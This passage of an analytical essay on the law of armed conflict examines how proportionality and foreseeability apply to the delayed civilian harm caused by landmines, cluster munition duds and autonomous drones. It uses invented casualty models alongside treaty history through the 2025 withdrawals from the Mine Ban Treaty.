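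Wood's argument also requires the commander to know roughly how many mistakes to expect. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard have argued that autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for this. Wood replies that they define the category narrowly, as weapons that learn, while many existing weapons are very predictable. In his view, a weapon must be predictable enough for its particular mission. He concedes that a weapon without limits on time and area "could present grave risks to large areas". His defence therefore covers weapons that operate briefly in places the commander understands, and it gets weaker the longer they operate.

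Armies may not keep to those limits. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will lead armies to abandon human targeting completely. This is a prediction about how armies will behave, so it doesn't refute Wood's reading of the law.

### Weapons that select and wait

Some weapons combine machine selection with a long wait. In March 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian deminers had found the POM-3, a new Russian anti-personnel mine, in the Kharkiv region. Rockets scatter it, a seismic sensor detects footsteps, and the mine throws up a charge that can kill or injure people within about 16 metres. Its sensor can separate footsteps from other vibrations, but a farmer's or a deminer's footsteps are much like a soldier's. Nobody can safely walk up to the mine, so clearance takes longer.

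Both armies in Ukraine have also landed attack drones beside roads, where the drones lie with their motors off until a vehicle passes. Usually an operator watches through the camera and decides when to strike. If software made that decision instead, the drone would be a sensor mine that can chase its target.

The invented minefield shows what better selection could do for weapons like these. As before, it has 1,000 mines, and each explosion hits one person. A walker sets off a pressure mine only by stepping on it, so the mine covers a strip about 25 centimetres wide. If a sensor covers a strip 10 metres wide, 40 times as many walkers cross it.

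| Trigger | Victims if mines last 20 years on average | Victims if mines last one day |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure plate | 422 | 0.1 |
| Sensor that fires at 1% of civilians, same reach | 7 | 0.001 |
| Sensor that fires at 1% of civilians, 40 times the reach | 226 | 0.04 |
| Sensor that fires at any footsteps, 40 times the reach | 967 | 4 |

A trigger that spares 99% of civilians cuts the number of victims of a permanent minefield from 422 to seven, but a longer reach cancels about half of the original improvement. Casualty records suggest that 422 is too high for most places. Lowering the encounter rate reduces every figure but doesn't change the order of the rows.

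In most of these comparisons, how long the mines last matters more than what triggers them. Mines that fire at any footsteps but last a day hit four civilians, while the most selective mines hit seven over 20 years. This assumes that every timer works. But an army that needed the ground closed for 30 days would have to lay a new field each day, and those fields would hit about 120 civilians in total. Selection can therefore make long-lasting mines less harmful, provided that the sensor spares 99% of civilians and keeps doing so.

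No known sensor can tell soldiers from civilians on foot, since both walk alike. Telling a tank from a tractor is easier, so the argument for smarter mines mostly concerns anti-vehicle mines. Even for vehicles, an error rate measured this year may not hold in ten years, when farmers may be driving surplus army trucks.

Even a perfect sensor recognises only a type of object, and whether that object is a lawful target also depends on the war. After the fighting ends, a tank that drives over a mine may belong to peacekeepers or to a neighbour now at peace. No lawful targets remain, so every attack is wrong, whatever the false engagement rate.

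Sensors also need electricity, which limits how long a weapon can select targets. If it has a contact fuze that outlasts the battery, it becomes an ordinary mine, still able to explode but no longer able to select targets.

A weapon that waits could also carry a radio receiver so that soldiers can switch it off when the front moves or a ceasefire begins, but jamming makes this difficult. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, which made them hard to jam but also meant that nobody could call them back. A ceasefire would stop such drones only if they had not yet been launched. Those already lying beside a road would keep attacking until their batteries ran out, much as the mines around Kherson still injure people.

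## Which later deaths a commander must count: the foreseeability test

In the invented examples, the drones hit all their victims within an hour of a launch, while most of the permanent minefield's 422 victims come to harm years after the army laid the mines. Whether a commander may lawfully order such a minefield depends partly on whether those later victims count. Under the proportionality rule, a commander must weigh military advantage against the civilian harm that an attack "may be expected to cause". The rule sets no explicit time limit on that harm, but lawyers disagree about whether the word "expected" implies one.

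### Greenwood's case for counting only the first hours

In May 2002 Britain presented a paper by Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, to governments discussing explosive remnants in Geneva. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions and the Proportionality Test*, Greenwood argued that the proportionality rule covers only the risk of submunitions exploding during a strike and in the hours immediately afterwards. He reasoned that nobody can assess later deaths at the time of the attack, because they depend on when residents come back, whether anyone clears the land, and other facts that the commander does not know.

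The law judges commanders on the information they could reasonably have had when they decided, not on hindsight. Robinson and Nohle (2016), in *Proportionality and precautions in attack*, start from the same principle but reject Greenwood's conclusion. They also cite observations that the British delegation circulated in November 2003, in which Greenwood read "expected" to mean more likely than not. On that reading, a commander would not have to count a harm with a 40% chance of happening, however soon it would come.

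The 2009 Harvard manual on air and missile warfare excludes effects that are too remote or that nobody could reasonably foresee, though its experts could not agree how far commanders must count indirect effects. Without any limit, an officer firing at a tank column would have to predict how the attack would affect the country decades later.

### The replies

Tim McCormack and Paramdeep Mtharu took the opposite view in the Asia Pacific Centre for Military Law's *Expected civilian damage and the proportionality equation* (2006), a paper for a conference reviewing the 1980 convention on conventional weapons. By then, many studies had recorded what percentage of munitions fail and how the duds harm civilians. They argued that commanders who plan to use such weapons where civilians live should take those findings into account.

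The conference's final declaration, of November 2006, calls the foreseeable effects of explosive remnants on civilians "a factor to be considered" in applying the rules on proportionality and precautions. Seventy-six states agreed to it by consensus, according to Robinson and Nohle. Human Rights Watch counts all the convention's members at the time, more than 100, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and Britain.

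The declaration makes a strict cut-off after a few hours hard to defend, since most effects of explosive remnants come later than that. But the sentence is in the preamble, and it does not specify how far ahead a commander must look or how much weight to give later harm.

Robinson and Nohle ask what a reasonable commander would have foreseen, and argue that data from past conflicts put commanders on notice. For example, Human Rights Watch reports that doctors in the Iraqi city of al-Hilla attributed about 250 civilian deaths and injuries between April and August 2003 to duds. A commander planning to fire cluster munitions at a city in 2006 could not plausibly claim that nobody knew duds could kill and injure civilians for months afterwards.

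In *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Gillard (2018) gives the most careful answer to Greenwood. She separates three questions that he treats as one.

The first test is causation. Harm counts if it would not have happened without the attack, unless it results from someone else's conduct and does not arise from the attack's physical effects. If the enemy executes prisoners in revenge for an air strike, the attacker need not count those deaths. But if sanctions prevent a country from repairing a waterworks that the strike damaged, the attacker must count the disease that follows. If a dud kills a farmer, his death counts even if the enemy's government should have cleared the field, because the munition's physical effects killed him.

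Gillard's second question is whether a reasonable person in the commander's place should have foreseen the harm, using information they had or could reasonably have obtained. Her third is how likely the harm is, which affects only how much weight it gets. A long interval between the attack and the injury can make the injury less likely and so reduce its weight, but it cannot remove the injury from the assessment. She declines to use "remoteness" as a separate test because those who propose it do not explain what it means.

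Her reading fits the text better than Greenwood's. The rule requires the military advantage, but not the harm, to be "concrete and direct." Her distinction also rebuts his main argument, because civilians' return and the clearance of munitions can make a later death improbable without making it unforeseeable.

### Where governments stand

The United States and Pakistan sided with Greenwood in the Geneva talks in 2005. Austria, Brazil, the Czech Republic, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland argued that later harm counts, even though all six held stockpiles of cluster munitions at the time, and Ireland agreed. Switzerland added that a high dud rate would reduce the number of lawful targets for such a weapon.

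New Zealand raised a strong objection to the short period in 2003. Civilians may have fled before an attack, or the presence of soldiers may keep them from moving about, so duds may hurt few people in the first hours. The only period Greenwood would count can therefore be the one in which duds do the least harm.

McCormack and two colleagues surveyed governments for the same talks. Of the governments that replied, 97% said that proportionality was relevant to munitions that may become explosive remnants, but they did not agree on how to apply it.

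By 2007 the American position was less strict. Ronald Bettauer, a State Department lawyer, debated the subject with Knut Dörmann, the head of the ICRC's legal division, at a conference recorded in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *The Conduct of Hostilities*. Bettauer accepted that a commander must take account of what he knows about a munition's reliability, which suggests that harm from duds counts. But he said the commander may also assume that the enemy will meet its own duties to mark and clear explosive remnants.

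Dörmann argued that civilians will predictably go out for food, water and medical care, and that clearance takes months or years even when there is money for it. Bettauer himself said that civilians are most likely to come across remnants just after a war. Gillard's paper also undermines the assumption about the enemy. She allows a commander to count repairs or other measures that would reduce harm, but only at their likely value, which she thinks is usually small because war is unpredictable. She finds it perverse for an army to justify more harm by expecting humanitarian agencies to deal with it.

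Greenwood had written that armies seemed to have considered the danger from duds "rarely if at all". Britain, which had presented Greenwood's paper, later said that its own forces had considered the risk from unexploded bomblets when they used the BL755 cluster bomb in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. The Ministry of Defence said this in correspondence with Moyes, who wrote on behalf of Landmine Action, a campaign group, and published the exchange in *Explosive remnants of war (ERW) and proportionality assessments under International Humanitarian Law* (2007). Moyes notes that each bomb carries 147 bomblets. Between 5% and 10% of them fail, so one bomb leaves about seven to 15 duds.

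Moyes asked for evidence, and the ministry replied that it had none. Its software could not estimate collateral damage for this weapon, so the ministry relied on commanders' judgement. It said written guidance existed but that releasing it could endanger troops. Moyes doubted that anyone had really weighed the risk. The ministry may have been right that its officers thought about duds, but they had no known way of estimating how many casualties to expect from seven to 15 duds, which made the risk hard to weigh.

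Military manuals offer little help in deciding which later deaths to count. The British manual of 2004, amended in 2013, tells commanders to bear in mind the foreseeable effects of an attack, and gives the example of burning fuel flowing from a depot into a residential area. The American manual of 2015 repeats a 1976 Air Force pamphlet on weapons whose foreseeable effects do disproportionate harm. A Spanish manual of 1996 uses similar language. None of these passages specifies how far ahead a commander must look, and Gillard found that manuals mostly repeat the wording of the 1977 Protocol.

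### Predicting a number without predicting a victim

The rule concerns the expected harm to civilians, and a commander can estimate how many people duds will hurt without knowing who they will be, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Greenwood is right that no commander can say which dud will hurt whom, but the rule does not require that.

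Greenwood could answer that houses mostly burn independently, while the facts he has in mind affect every dud in a field at once. Suppose there is an even chance that deminers clear a field of 123 duds before anyone returns, and an even chance that farmers go straight back and each dud has a 2% chance of hitting someone. The expected number of victims is 1.2, but there will be none if the field is cleared first and about 2.5 on average if the farmers go straight back. An estimate for one field can therefore be badly wrong, even if estimates for a hundred fields in different wars are about right on average. The historical record varies just as widely, from the Falklands to Laos.

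Commanders face the same uncertainty about immediate harm. They often do not know whether a building is empty, and a wrong guess affects everyone inside at once, yet nobody concludes that the people inside don't count. Uncertainty about later deaths justifies using a range of estimates rather than assuming zero, which is also an estimate and usually a bad one on farmland.

### Ten shells on desert and on farmland

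Ten M483A1 shells would leave about 21 duds at the 2.35% dud rate the United States claimed, and about 123 at the Army's earlier figure of 14%. The table uses a 1% chance that a dud on farmland eventually hits a civilian, which is a generous reading of the Laotian record, and a 0.01% chance for a dud in an almost empty desert.

| Where the ten shells land | Duds | Expected later victims |
|---|---|---|
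| Desert, 2.35% dud rate | 21 | 0.002 |
| Desert, 14% dud rate | 123 | 0.01 |
| Farmland, 2.35% dud rate | 21 | 0.2 |
| Farmland, 14% dud rate | 123 | 1.2 |

In these figures, the place matters more than the dud rate, because the assumed risk per dud varies by a factor of 100 and the dud rate by a factor of six. Gillard names both considerations in discussing how much weight to give harm from submunitions. In the desert, a commander can note the later harm and reasonably set it aside. On farmland, the later harm may be as large as the harm on the day of the attack, particularly if the farmers left before it.

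Greenwood's other reading, that harm counts only if it is more likely than not, works badly here. At the 14% rate, the chance that at least one of the 123 duds from ten shells harms someone is about 71%, so the commander would have to count a victim. A single shell leaves about 12 duds and a chance of about 12%, so the commander could ignore the risk. The chance passes one half between five shells (46%) and six (52%). An army that treated the ten shells as ten separate attacks would never have to count anyone, although the same duds would lie in the same field.

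An attack can still be lawful when its later victims are counted. One later casualty is unlikely to be excessive if the ten shells stop a tank company from overrunning a town, but it might be if they destroy two supply trucks. Human Rights Watch argues that most cluster munition attacks are illegal once later harm counts, particularly in populated areas. Its evidence does not quite establish this, because it consists of casualties from whole campaigns, such as about 200 in Lebanon after 2006. Several hundred strikes could produce that total even if they averaged less than one later casualty each.

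Lawyers have not found a good way to deal with such totals. Many governments hold that the advantage should be weighed for "the attack considered as a whole", and Gillard concludes that the harm must be weighed for the same whole. If an army needs twenty strikes to silence a group of anti-aircraft guns, it should add up the harm from all twenty. But she finds little support for adding up the harm from unrelated strikes that are each lawful. She suggests that repeated high harm instead raises the question of whether the attacker took the precautions the law requires.

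The precautions rule may matter more for duds than proportionality does. The ICRC holds that incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. Even a proportionate strike on farmland can therefore be unlawful if ordinary shells would have worked. If it took 100 ordinary shells to replace the ten cluster shells, and 5% of them failed, they would leave five duds instead of 123, but they might also do more damage on the day. Bettauer made that point in defence of cluster munitions, and it is fair where civilians are still present. On farmland that everyone has left, ordinary shells would usually be the better choice.

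Gillard points out in *Some Reflections on the "Incidental Harm" Side of Proportionality Assessments* that the rule protects an army's own civilians as well as the enemy's. Ukraine must therefore count the expected harm to farmers who will return to fields it shells on its own territory. Greenwood's argument from ignorance is weakest in this case, since a government usually expects its own people to go home and can plan the clearance itself. That plan may reduce the expected harm, provided Ukraine holds the land after the war.

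### If the duds count as an advantage

Duds can also be useful to the army that fires them, because unexploded submunitions may keep enemy soldiers out of an area for months. Governments discussed this effect in 2006. Gillard argues that an army that counts it as a military advantage must also count civilian harm over the same period.

An army might reverse her rule and argue that if the advantage lasts only an hour, it need count only an hour of harm. In the invented minefield example, the army needs the ground closed for 30 days, and only about three of the 422 victims are harmed in that time. Counting only the harm from those 30 days would leave the rest out of the assessment.

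Gillard's Chatham House paper treats the time between attack and injury as relevant only to how much weight the injury gets, so she cannot mean that harm stops counting when the claimed advantage ends. The period of the advantage can still affect how far ahead an army must look for harm, if it is treated as a minimum. The army must then look at least as far ahead as the advantage it claims, and must also count any later harm that it can foresee. For a permanent minefield, this means weighing 30 days of advantage against 20 years of harm.

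The 1996 protocol on mines supports this for mines. Its list of things to consider when taking precautions includes the short- and long-term effect on local civilians "for the duration of the minefield". A defender of Greenwood could say that states put this in a special protocol because the general rule did not require it. But the protocol also repeats the general proportionality rule for mines, and a dud that explodes when a farmer moves it acts much like a mine.

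### "Temporally indiscriminate" weapons

Virgil Wiebe, an American law professor, made a more sweeping argument in 2000, which Human Rights Watch quotes. He called cluster munitions "temporally indiscriminate" because so many of their submunitions fail to explode and become, in effect, mines. Even a well-aimed attack can therefore harm people who come along later. Wiebe concluded that cluster munitions are inherently indiscriminate, which would make them unlawful whatever the military advantage of a particular strike.

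The Protocol forbids weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. In the Lieber Institute's *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of "Incidental" Civilian Harm* (2025), Aurel Sari explains that this clause concerns attacks that are aimed at lawful targets but do not discriminate enough, including those that cause excessive civilian harm. He adds that a mine may hurt a civilian without affecting any soldier at that moment, and that the 1996 protocol still treats such harm as incidental. On his account, a death years after the attack falls under the proportionality rule and does not show that the army attacked civilians.

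This seems right about the law, and it limits what we can conclude from Wiebe's phrase. At the 14% dud rate, the same ten shells cause an expected 0.01 later casualties in the desert and 1.2 on farmland, so their effects are not equally uncontrollable everywhere. But the phrase identifies a fault that accuracy tests miss, since a gun crew that hits its target exactly still has no influence over who walks there in the following decade.

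### Whether an autonomous attack is the launch or the strike

A shell explodes seconds after the decision to fire it, but an autonomous weapon can strike hours after the decision to use it. What the commander must foresee therefore depends on when the attack takes place. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation. The alternative view is that it takes place when the weapon fires, because the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" and a drone that is only circling has not yet done any violence.

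It makes more sense to treat the attack as beginning at the launch and continuing until the drone strikes or lands. If only the strike counted as the attack, the rule would bind nobody, because the commander could say at the launch that no attack had begun, and no person would be making a decision at the strike. Gillard likewise says commanders must assess the harm when they plan or launch an attack, although they must also act on what they learn while it is under way.

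This makes the launch harder to justify, because the advantage is also uncertain at that point. Gillard notes that an advantage counts only at its likely value, and a hypothetical one does not count at all. In the earlier example of the district from which the enemy withdraws, a commander who launches drones one day at a time can stop after the first day, but one who launches them once for the whole week must justify all 69 wrong attacks in advance, against 38 correct ones.

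An army could also make the risk to civilians look small by considering each launch alone. Each flight over the invented mountain road has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting a civilian, which seems acceptable for a chance to destroy a military vehicle. But closing the road for 30 days takes all 720 flights, so on Gillard's account the army should treat them as one attack and weigh all 3.6 expected civilian victims against the closure.

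### Errors of a kind that nobody has seen

Greenwood's complaint about missing information applies more to autonomous weapons than to duds. Armies have decades of data on submunitions, but nobody outside the armies in Ukraine can calculate how often autonomous drones hit the wrong target. A drone may also fail in ways its engineers did not foresee.

A reasonable commander has to foresee civilians being hit by mistake, but does not need to know what kind of mistake the weapon will make. A gunner does not need to know whether the next dud will result from mud, a tangled ribbon or a jammed screw. Similarly, a drone's commander can foresee civilians being hit by mistake without predicting that the software will take a broom for a rifle.

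Not knowing how often the weapon errs is a more serious obstacle. About 300 test encounters without a mistake would be good evidence that its error rate is below 1%, but only in conditions like those of the test. In the earlier example of a shared fault, there is a 1 in 100 chance that an unfamiliar make of tractor raises the number of civilians hit in a campaign from about seven to about 727. A test in another country would probably not include that tractor.

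If someone warns the commander of that chance, which deaths the commander must count depends on the meaning of "expected". If it means more likely than not, the commander may ignore the bad campaign. If harm is instead weighted by its likelihood, the bad campaign accounts for half of the 14.4 expected victims.

The readings also change how the drones compare with longer-lasting weapons. The table's figures leave out people hit by submunitions that explode on landing.

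| | Expected victims in all | Counted if only the attack and the next few hours matter | Counted if harm must be more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent field of 1,000 mines | 422 | About 0.1 | 422 for the field, but none for any one mine |
| Ten shells on farmland, 14% duds | 1.2 | Close to 0 | 1 for the strike, but none for any one shell |
| 720 drone flights with a possible shared fault | 14.4 | 14.4 | 7 |

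If a commander counts only the first hours, the drones look more than 100 times as harmful as the minefield, although the minefield eventually hits about 29 times as many people. If each mine had a 1% risk of hitting someone, the field would hit only 10 people, fewer than the drones. The commander could not tell the two minefields apart, because both would hit almost no one in the first hours.

Under Gillard's approach, the delay before a mine injures someone matters only because it leaves more time for demining, fencing or decay to prevent the injury. The estimate of 422 already allows for that, since it includes the rate at which mines stop being dangerous. A commander who reduced it again because the victims come late would be counting the same fact twice.

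A commander cannot weigh a possible fault that nobody can quantify, but can limit the damage it could do without guessing what the fault will be. The commander can launch the drones one after another, review the results every day, and keep each flight short and its area small.

### Ignorance and recklessness

A commander who launches a drone knowing that nobody has measured its error rate is reckless in the ordinary sense of knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. A 2010 US Army legal handbook, which Robinson and Nohle quote, gives two questions for judging commanders, whether they gathered a reasonable amount of information and whether they acted reasonably on it. An officer who knows the 14% dud rate and shells farmland to hit two trucks may fail the second test. Sending untested software over a town fails the first, and the officer cannot use the resulting ignorance as an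 excuse.

Recent legal writing leaves some room for honest mistakes. Sari notes that an attack on what the attacker believed to be a lawful target does not become indiscriminate just because the target turns out to be civilian. Wood, who defends autonomous weapons, still expects commanders to know a weapon's weaknesses and avoid using it where they would matter. These positions can both be right. A commander who learned from tests that a drone confuses tractors with tanks, and sent it over a desert, has a good defence if it hits the one tractor there. That defence is weaker if the drone hits a tractor over farmland at harvest time, because the tests made that harm foreseeable.

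Criminal law requires more than the Protocol does. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the attacker must launch the attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause clearly excessive harm. A commander who never asked about the error rate may not have had that knowledge, although a reasonable person would have asked. The state can therefore have broken the proportionality rule when no individual is guilty of this crime, which leaves open who is morally to blame. The same gap between state and individual legal responsibility exists for mines and cluster munitions, but their published casualty records make it harder to claim ignorance.

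### Attacks that nobody can cancel

The duty to foresee harm continues after launch. The Protocol requires commanders to cancel or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm is likely to be excessive. Soldiers cannot call back a mine, or a drone that has no radio receiver. If residents return the next morning, the people who laid the mines may learn of it and still be unable to prevent explosions unless they can reach the field.

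A weapon is not unlawful merely because nobody can call it back, since the same is true of an artillery shell. Such weapons differ in how much can change before they strike. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day of something that would oblige a commander to call off the attack, such as a ceasefire or the return of residents. The chance that this happens before the weapon strikes is about three in a million for a shell in the air for 30 seconds, 0.04% for a drone on a one-hour flight, and 26% for a drone that waits beside a road for 30 days. For a mine, it reaches 97% within a year.

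A commander who gives up the power to cancel must therefore include those events in the assessment at the start. They hardly change the result for the one-hour drone, but they are close to certain for the mine. A commander who lays permanent mines should therefore plan for most of their active life to come after the reason for laying them has gone.

How long the duty to cancel an attack lasts again depends on when the attack ends. If laying the mines is the whole attack, the duty ends when the soldiers finish laying them. If the attack continues until each mine explodes or stops working, the duty lasts for decades, and the army can meet it only by clearing the mines or keeping people away from them. The second view is more consistent with treating a drone's attack as starting at launch and ending at the strike. It would also make Bettauer's assumption about the enemy harder to defend, because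 an army cannot transfer its duty to cancel to its opponent.

Self-destruct timers offer a partial substitute, since they end the attack at a time fixed in advance. They need no radio link, so jamming cannot defeat them, but the American field manual expects 2% to 5% of such mines to outlast their timers. The timers also cannot adjust to events. Soldiers have to choose the setting before they know how long they will need the ground closed, and if a ceasefire begins on the first day, a mine set for 15 days will still endanger civilians for two weeks.

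## How treaties limit each property

A 1907 treaty was the first to limit how long a weapon could stay dangerous. During the Russo-Japanese War a few years earlier, mines had drifted through the seas off neutral China, and the Chinese delegate told the peace conference at The Hague that they had killed 500 to 600 of his compatriots. Later treaties limit how long a weapon stays dangerous, what can set it off, or both.

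### One hour at sea

The Hague convention on automatic submarine contact mines forbade navies to lay unanchored mines unless they became harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them ceased to control them. Anchored mines could stay live for years, but they had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose.

A contact mine explodes against a ferry as readily as against a warship, and the convention did not change that. It limited how long a mine could stay active, but only for mines whose position nobody could know. For anchored mines, it relied on keeping ships away. Navies that stopped watching a minefield had to announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allowed and remove their mines after the war. In terms of the earlier formulas, the one-hour rule reduced the active time and the announcements reduced the encounter rate.

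A one-hour limit would be strict for some modern weapons. A drone with no radio receiver leaves its operator's control at launch, so under a similar rule it would have to be harmless an hour later. The drones in the invented mountain road example would meet this limit, but a drone that waits beside a road for 30 days would not.

### The 1996 bargain

The 1996 protocol on mines limits the lasting danger of anti-personnel mines in two ways. An army that lays them by hand can fit them with self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms, or it can put them in a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor. Nobody can reliably fence mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, so these must have the mechanisms. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

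Together, the two figures limit how often the backup battery shutdown may fail. If 10% of the timers fail, the shutdown may fail in at most 1% of the remaining mines. If 2% of the timers fail, the low end of the range expected in the American field manual, the limit rises to 5%.

The percentages cover only "activated" mines, so a mine that lands without arming doesn't count, though deminers still have to deal with it. The limits apply to how a government designs and builds its mines, and no outside inspector tests the mines. Governments that could not comply immediately could take up to nine more years to do so. An army no longer has to guard a fenced minefield if an enemy attack forces it out of the area, and the people who know where the mines lie are likely to leave at the same time.

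The drafters did foresee one way a mine can stay dangerous after its battery dies. Some mines have an anti-handling device, a second trigger that fires when someone moves the mine. The protocol bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can still work after the mine has stopped working.

### Why the 1997 ban has no exception for timers

Campaigners thought the protocol far too weak. Canada invited governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the Geneva talks, where any country could block a decision. The resulting Mine Ban Treaty covers every mine designed to explode when a person touches or comes near it, however briefly it stays armed. Members may not use, make, store or transfer such mines, and they have ten years to clear the ones on their territory.

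The same explosive charge remains lawful if a soldier watches the ground and sets it off. The treaty therefore limits how a weapon selects its victims, and it bans mines whether they last four hours or 40 years.

The United States asked for an exception at the final talks in Oslo in September 1997. Its forces pack self-destructing anti-personnel mines together with anti-tank mines so that enemy soldiers cannot easily remove the anti-tank ones. President Bill Clinton argued that these anti-personnel mines destroy or deactivate themselves soon after use and are not the ones that maim civilians years after a war. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not sign.

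Supporters of a total ban refused to exempt self-destructing mines partly because such mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child while they are live. Timers also fail, so farmers and deminers have to treat every mine they find as dangerous. An exception would have favoured rich armies that could afford the technology, and other governments would have asked for exceptions of their own. A total ban is also easier to enforce, since any anti-personnel mine in an army's depot is a violation and nobody has to test its fuze.

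Whether refusing an exception for short-lived mines protected civilians depends on what armies would otherwise have done. On the invented figures, one permanent minefield does as much harm as about 98 fields with timers. An exception would have saved lives if armies had replaced permanent mines with short-lived ones, but it would have caused more deaths if armies that were ready to give up mines altogether had kept the short-lived kind. The effect also depends on how reliable the timers are, and the contractor's count of surviving mines in Kuwait gave negotiators good reason to distrust official failure rates.

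### Five conditions for a cluster munition

Cluster munitions have caused both harms for at least 80 years. Ahmed and Abeel, who work for the ICRC, describe a Second World War raid on the British port of Grimsby in which three-quarters of the submunitions failed to explode as intended. Three-quarters of the 61 casualties occurred after the attack, and children carried some of the submunitions home.

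In the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), governments banned cluster munitions but left out a small group of weapons with several submunitions. To qualify, a weapon must meet all five of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object".
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
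- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The stated purposes of the conditions are to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The third condition concerns discrimination, and the last two concern persistence. The limits on number and weight help with both, because a few heavy submunitions cannot cover a town and can leave only a few duds.

The M85 fails every condition. Each shell holds 49 light submunitions that explode on whatever they hit. Their self-destruct device is a burning fuse, and they have no battery to run down. The CBU-105, used in Yemen, searches for individual vehicles, but its 40 skeets are far over the limit. The XM1208, the Pentagon's new shell, meets the first condition because it releases nine submunitions, but it fails the third because they burst in the air without searching for a target.

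The German SMArt 155 and the French and Swedish BONUS artillery shells generally fall outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions' ban. Each shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground for vehicles as they fall. Even at a 14% dud rate, ten such shells would leave about three duds from their 20 submunitions, compared with 123 from ten of the old American M483A1 shells.

None of the five conditions sets a maximum failure rate. The convention requires a self-destruction mechanism that "secures the destruction" of the munition, but it does not specify how often the mechanism must work. The 1996 protocol sets percentages but does not limit the number of mines. The choice made by the convention's drafters makes sense after the M85's record in Lebanon. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions in a depot, but cannot tell there how often they will fail in the field.

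The condition on targets is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns what the submunition is designed to do and sets no maximum error rate. A submunition that often mistook tractors for tanks could still qualify, because it would engage a single object each time. A buyer has to rely on the ordinary rule of distinction and on its own tests to exclude such a weapon.

Armies that want cluster munitions object that the exempt shells, which carry two submunitions that search for vehicles, are of little use against infantry spread over several fields. Ahmed and Abeel reply that little evidence supports the military case for cluster munitions. They cite a 2008 study by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found that many of the stockpiled weapons had a more modest effect than usually assumed and that none was indispensable. They add that armies developed these weapons mainly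 against massed armour, which has largely disappeared from the battlefield, and that precision munitions and drones make them look outdated in that role. This argument is persuasive for tanks, but the study is 18 years old, and governments have since gone back to using and buying the weapons for other purposes.

According to Ahmed and Abeel, 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 180 million submunitions. Each munition held about 120 submunitions on average, more than twelve times what the exemption allows. Britain copied the five conditions into its own law, the *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010*.

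The wording has odd results for drones. A missile that released eight five-kilogram attack drones could satisfy the five conditions if the drones had both safety features, but one that released 20 small drones could not. The convention separately covers bomblets released from dispensers fixed to aircraft, but it defines a bomblet as "not self-propelled". A large drone that carries 20 small attack drones to the front and flies home may therefore fall outside the ban.

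### The gap for anti-vehicle mines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty concerns mines that people set off, and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does not apply to mines. Only the 1996 protocol on mines therefore covers anti-vehicle mines with sensors, which can select their targets and also stay dangerous for years. Under the protocol, mines scattered from a distance must have self-destruction or self-neutralisation with a backup only "to the extent feasible". The protocol sets no time limit for mines that soldiers bury by hand, but the army must record where they are and clear them once the fighting ends.

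In the early 2000s, the United States and about 30 other governments proposed requiring timers on anti-vehicle mines outside fenced areas. The proposal failed because the Geneva talks work by consensus and a few governments, including Russia's, refused to agree.

The protocol also treats sensors and pressure plates alike. Its rules do not depend on how well a sensor spares civilians, so an army gains no legal advantage from fitting a better one.

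It is unclear whether an autonomous drone lying beside a road counts as a mine. The 2008 convention defines a mine as a munition "designed to be placed under, on or near the ground" and exploded by a person or vehicle, and the mine treaties use similar words. If software made the drone strike when a person came near, it would do what an anti-personnel mine does. Its maker could argue that the drone is designed to fly and lands only to save its battery. If that argument is accepted, a member of the 1997 treaty could use the drone but not an anti-personnel mine.

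### Governments that have left

According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice of withdrawal from the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so Poland, the last of the five, left in February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition convention in March 2025.

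The five governments based their case on the military threat, not on improvements to mines such as self-destruct timers. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states wrote that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend them. Russia is not a member of the treaty. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, made much the same case and promised to use mines responsibly. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, added that his country had no plans to develop, store or use the banned mines.

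After leaving the treaty, all five countries are still bound by the 1996 protocol. Any anti-personnel mines they scatter must have timers, and any they lay by hand must either have timers or be fenced off. A country defending its own territory also has strong reasons to map its mines, since its own citizens will farm the land afterwards. Those maps would reduce later harm, as long as the front does not move and make them useless.

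Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. So on 21 July 2025, Ukraine announced instead that it was suspending its obligations until the end of the war. Its government argued that Russia's unrestricted use of mines gave the Russian army an unfair advantage. Human Rights Watch calls the suspension unlawful because governments cannot waive the treaty's prohibitions during armed conflict, and several members have formally objected.

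The treaty seems to bar members from suspending the ban during a war, since a ban on a weapon of war would mean little if they could. Ukraine is also right that the rules are unequal, but the members accepted that inequality when they agreed to a ban that applies "under any circumstances".

In November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines that need a battery to explode. Officials said the mines would become inert after four hours to two weeks. Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, argued that they would be much safer than the mines Ukraine was making for itself. The negotiators of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty had rejected this argument for exempting short-lived mines, and the treaty's members may not acquire such mines whatever their lifespan.

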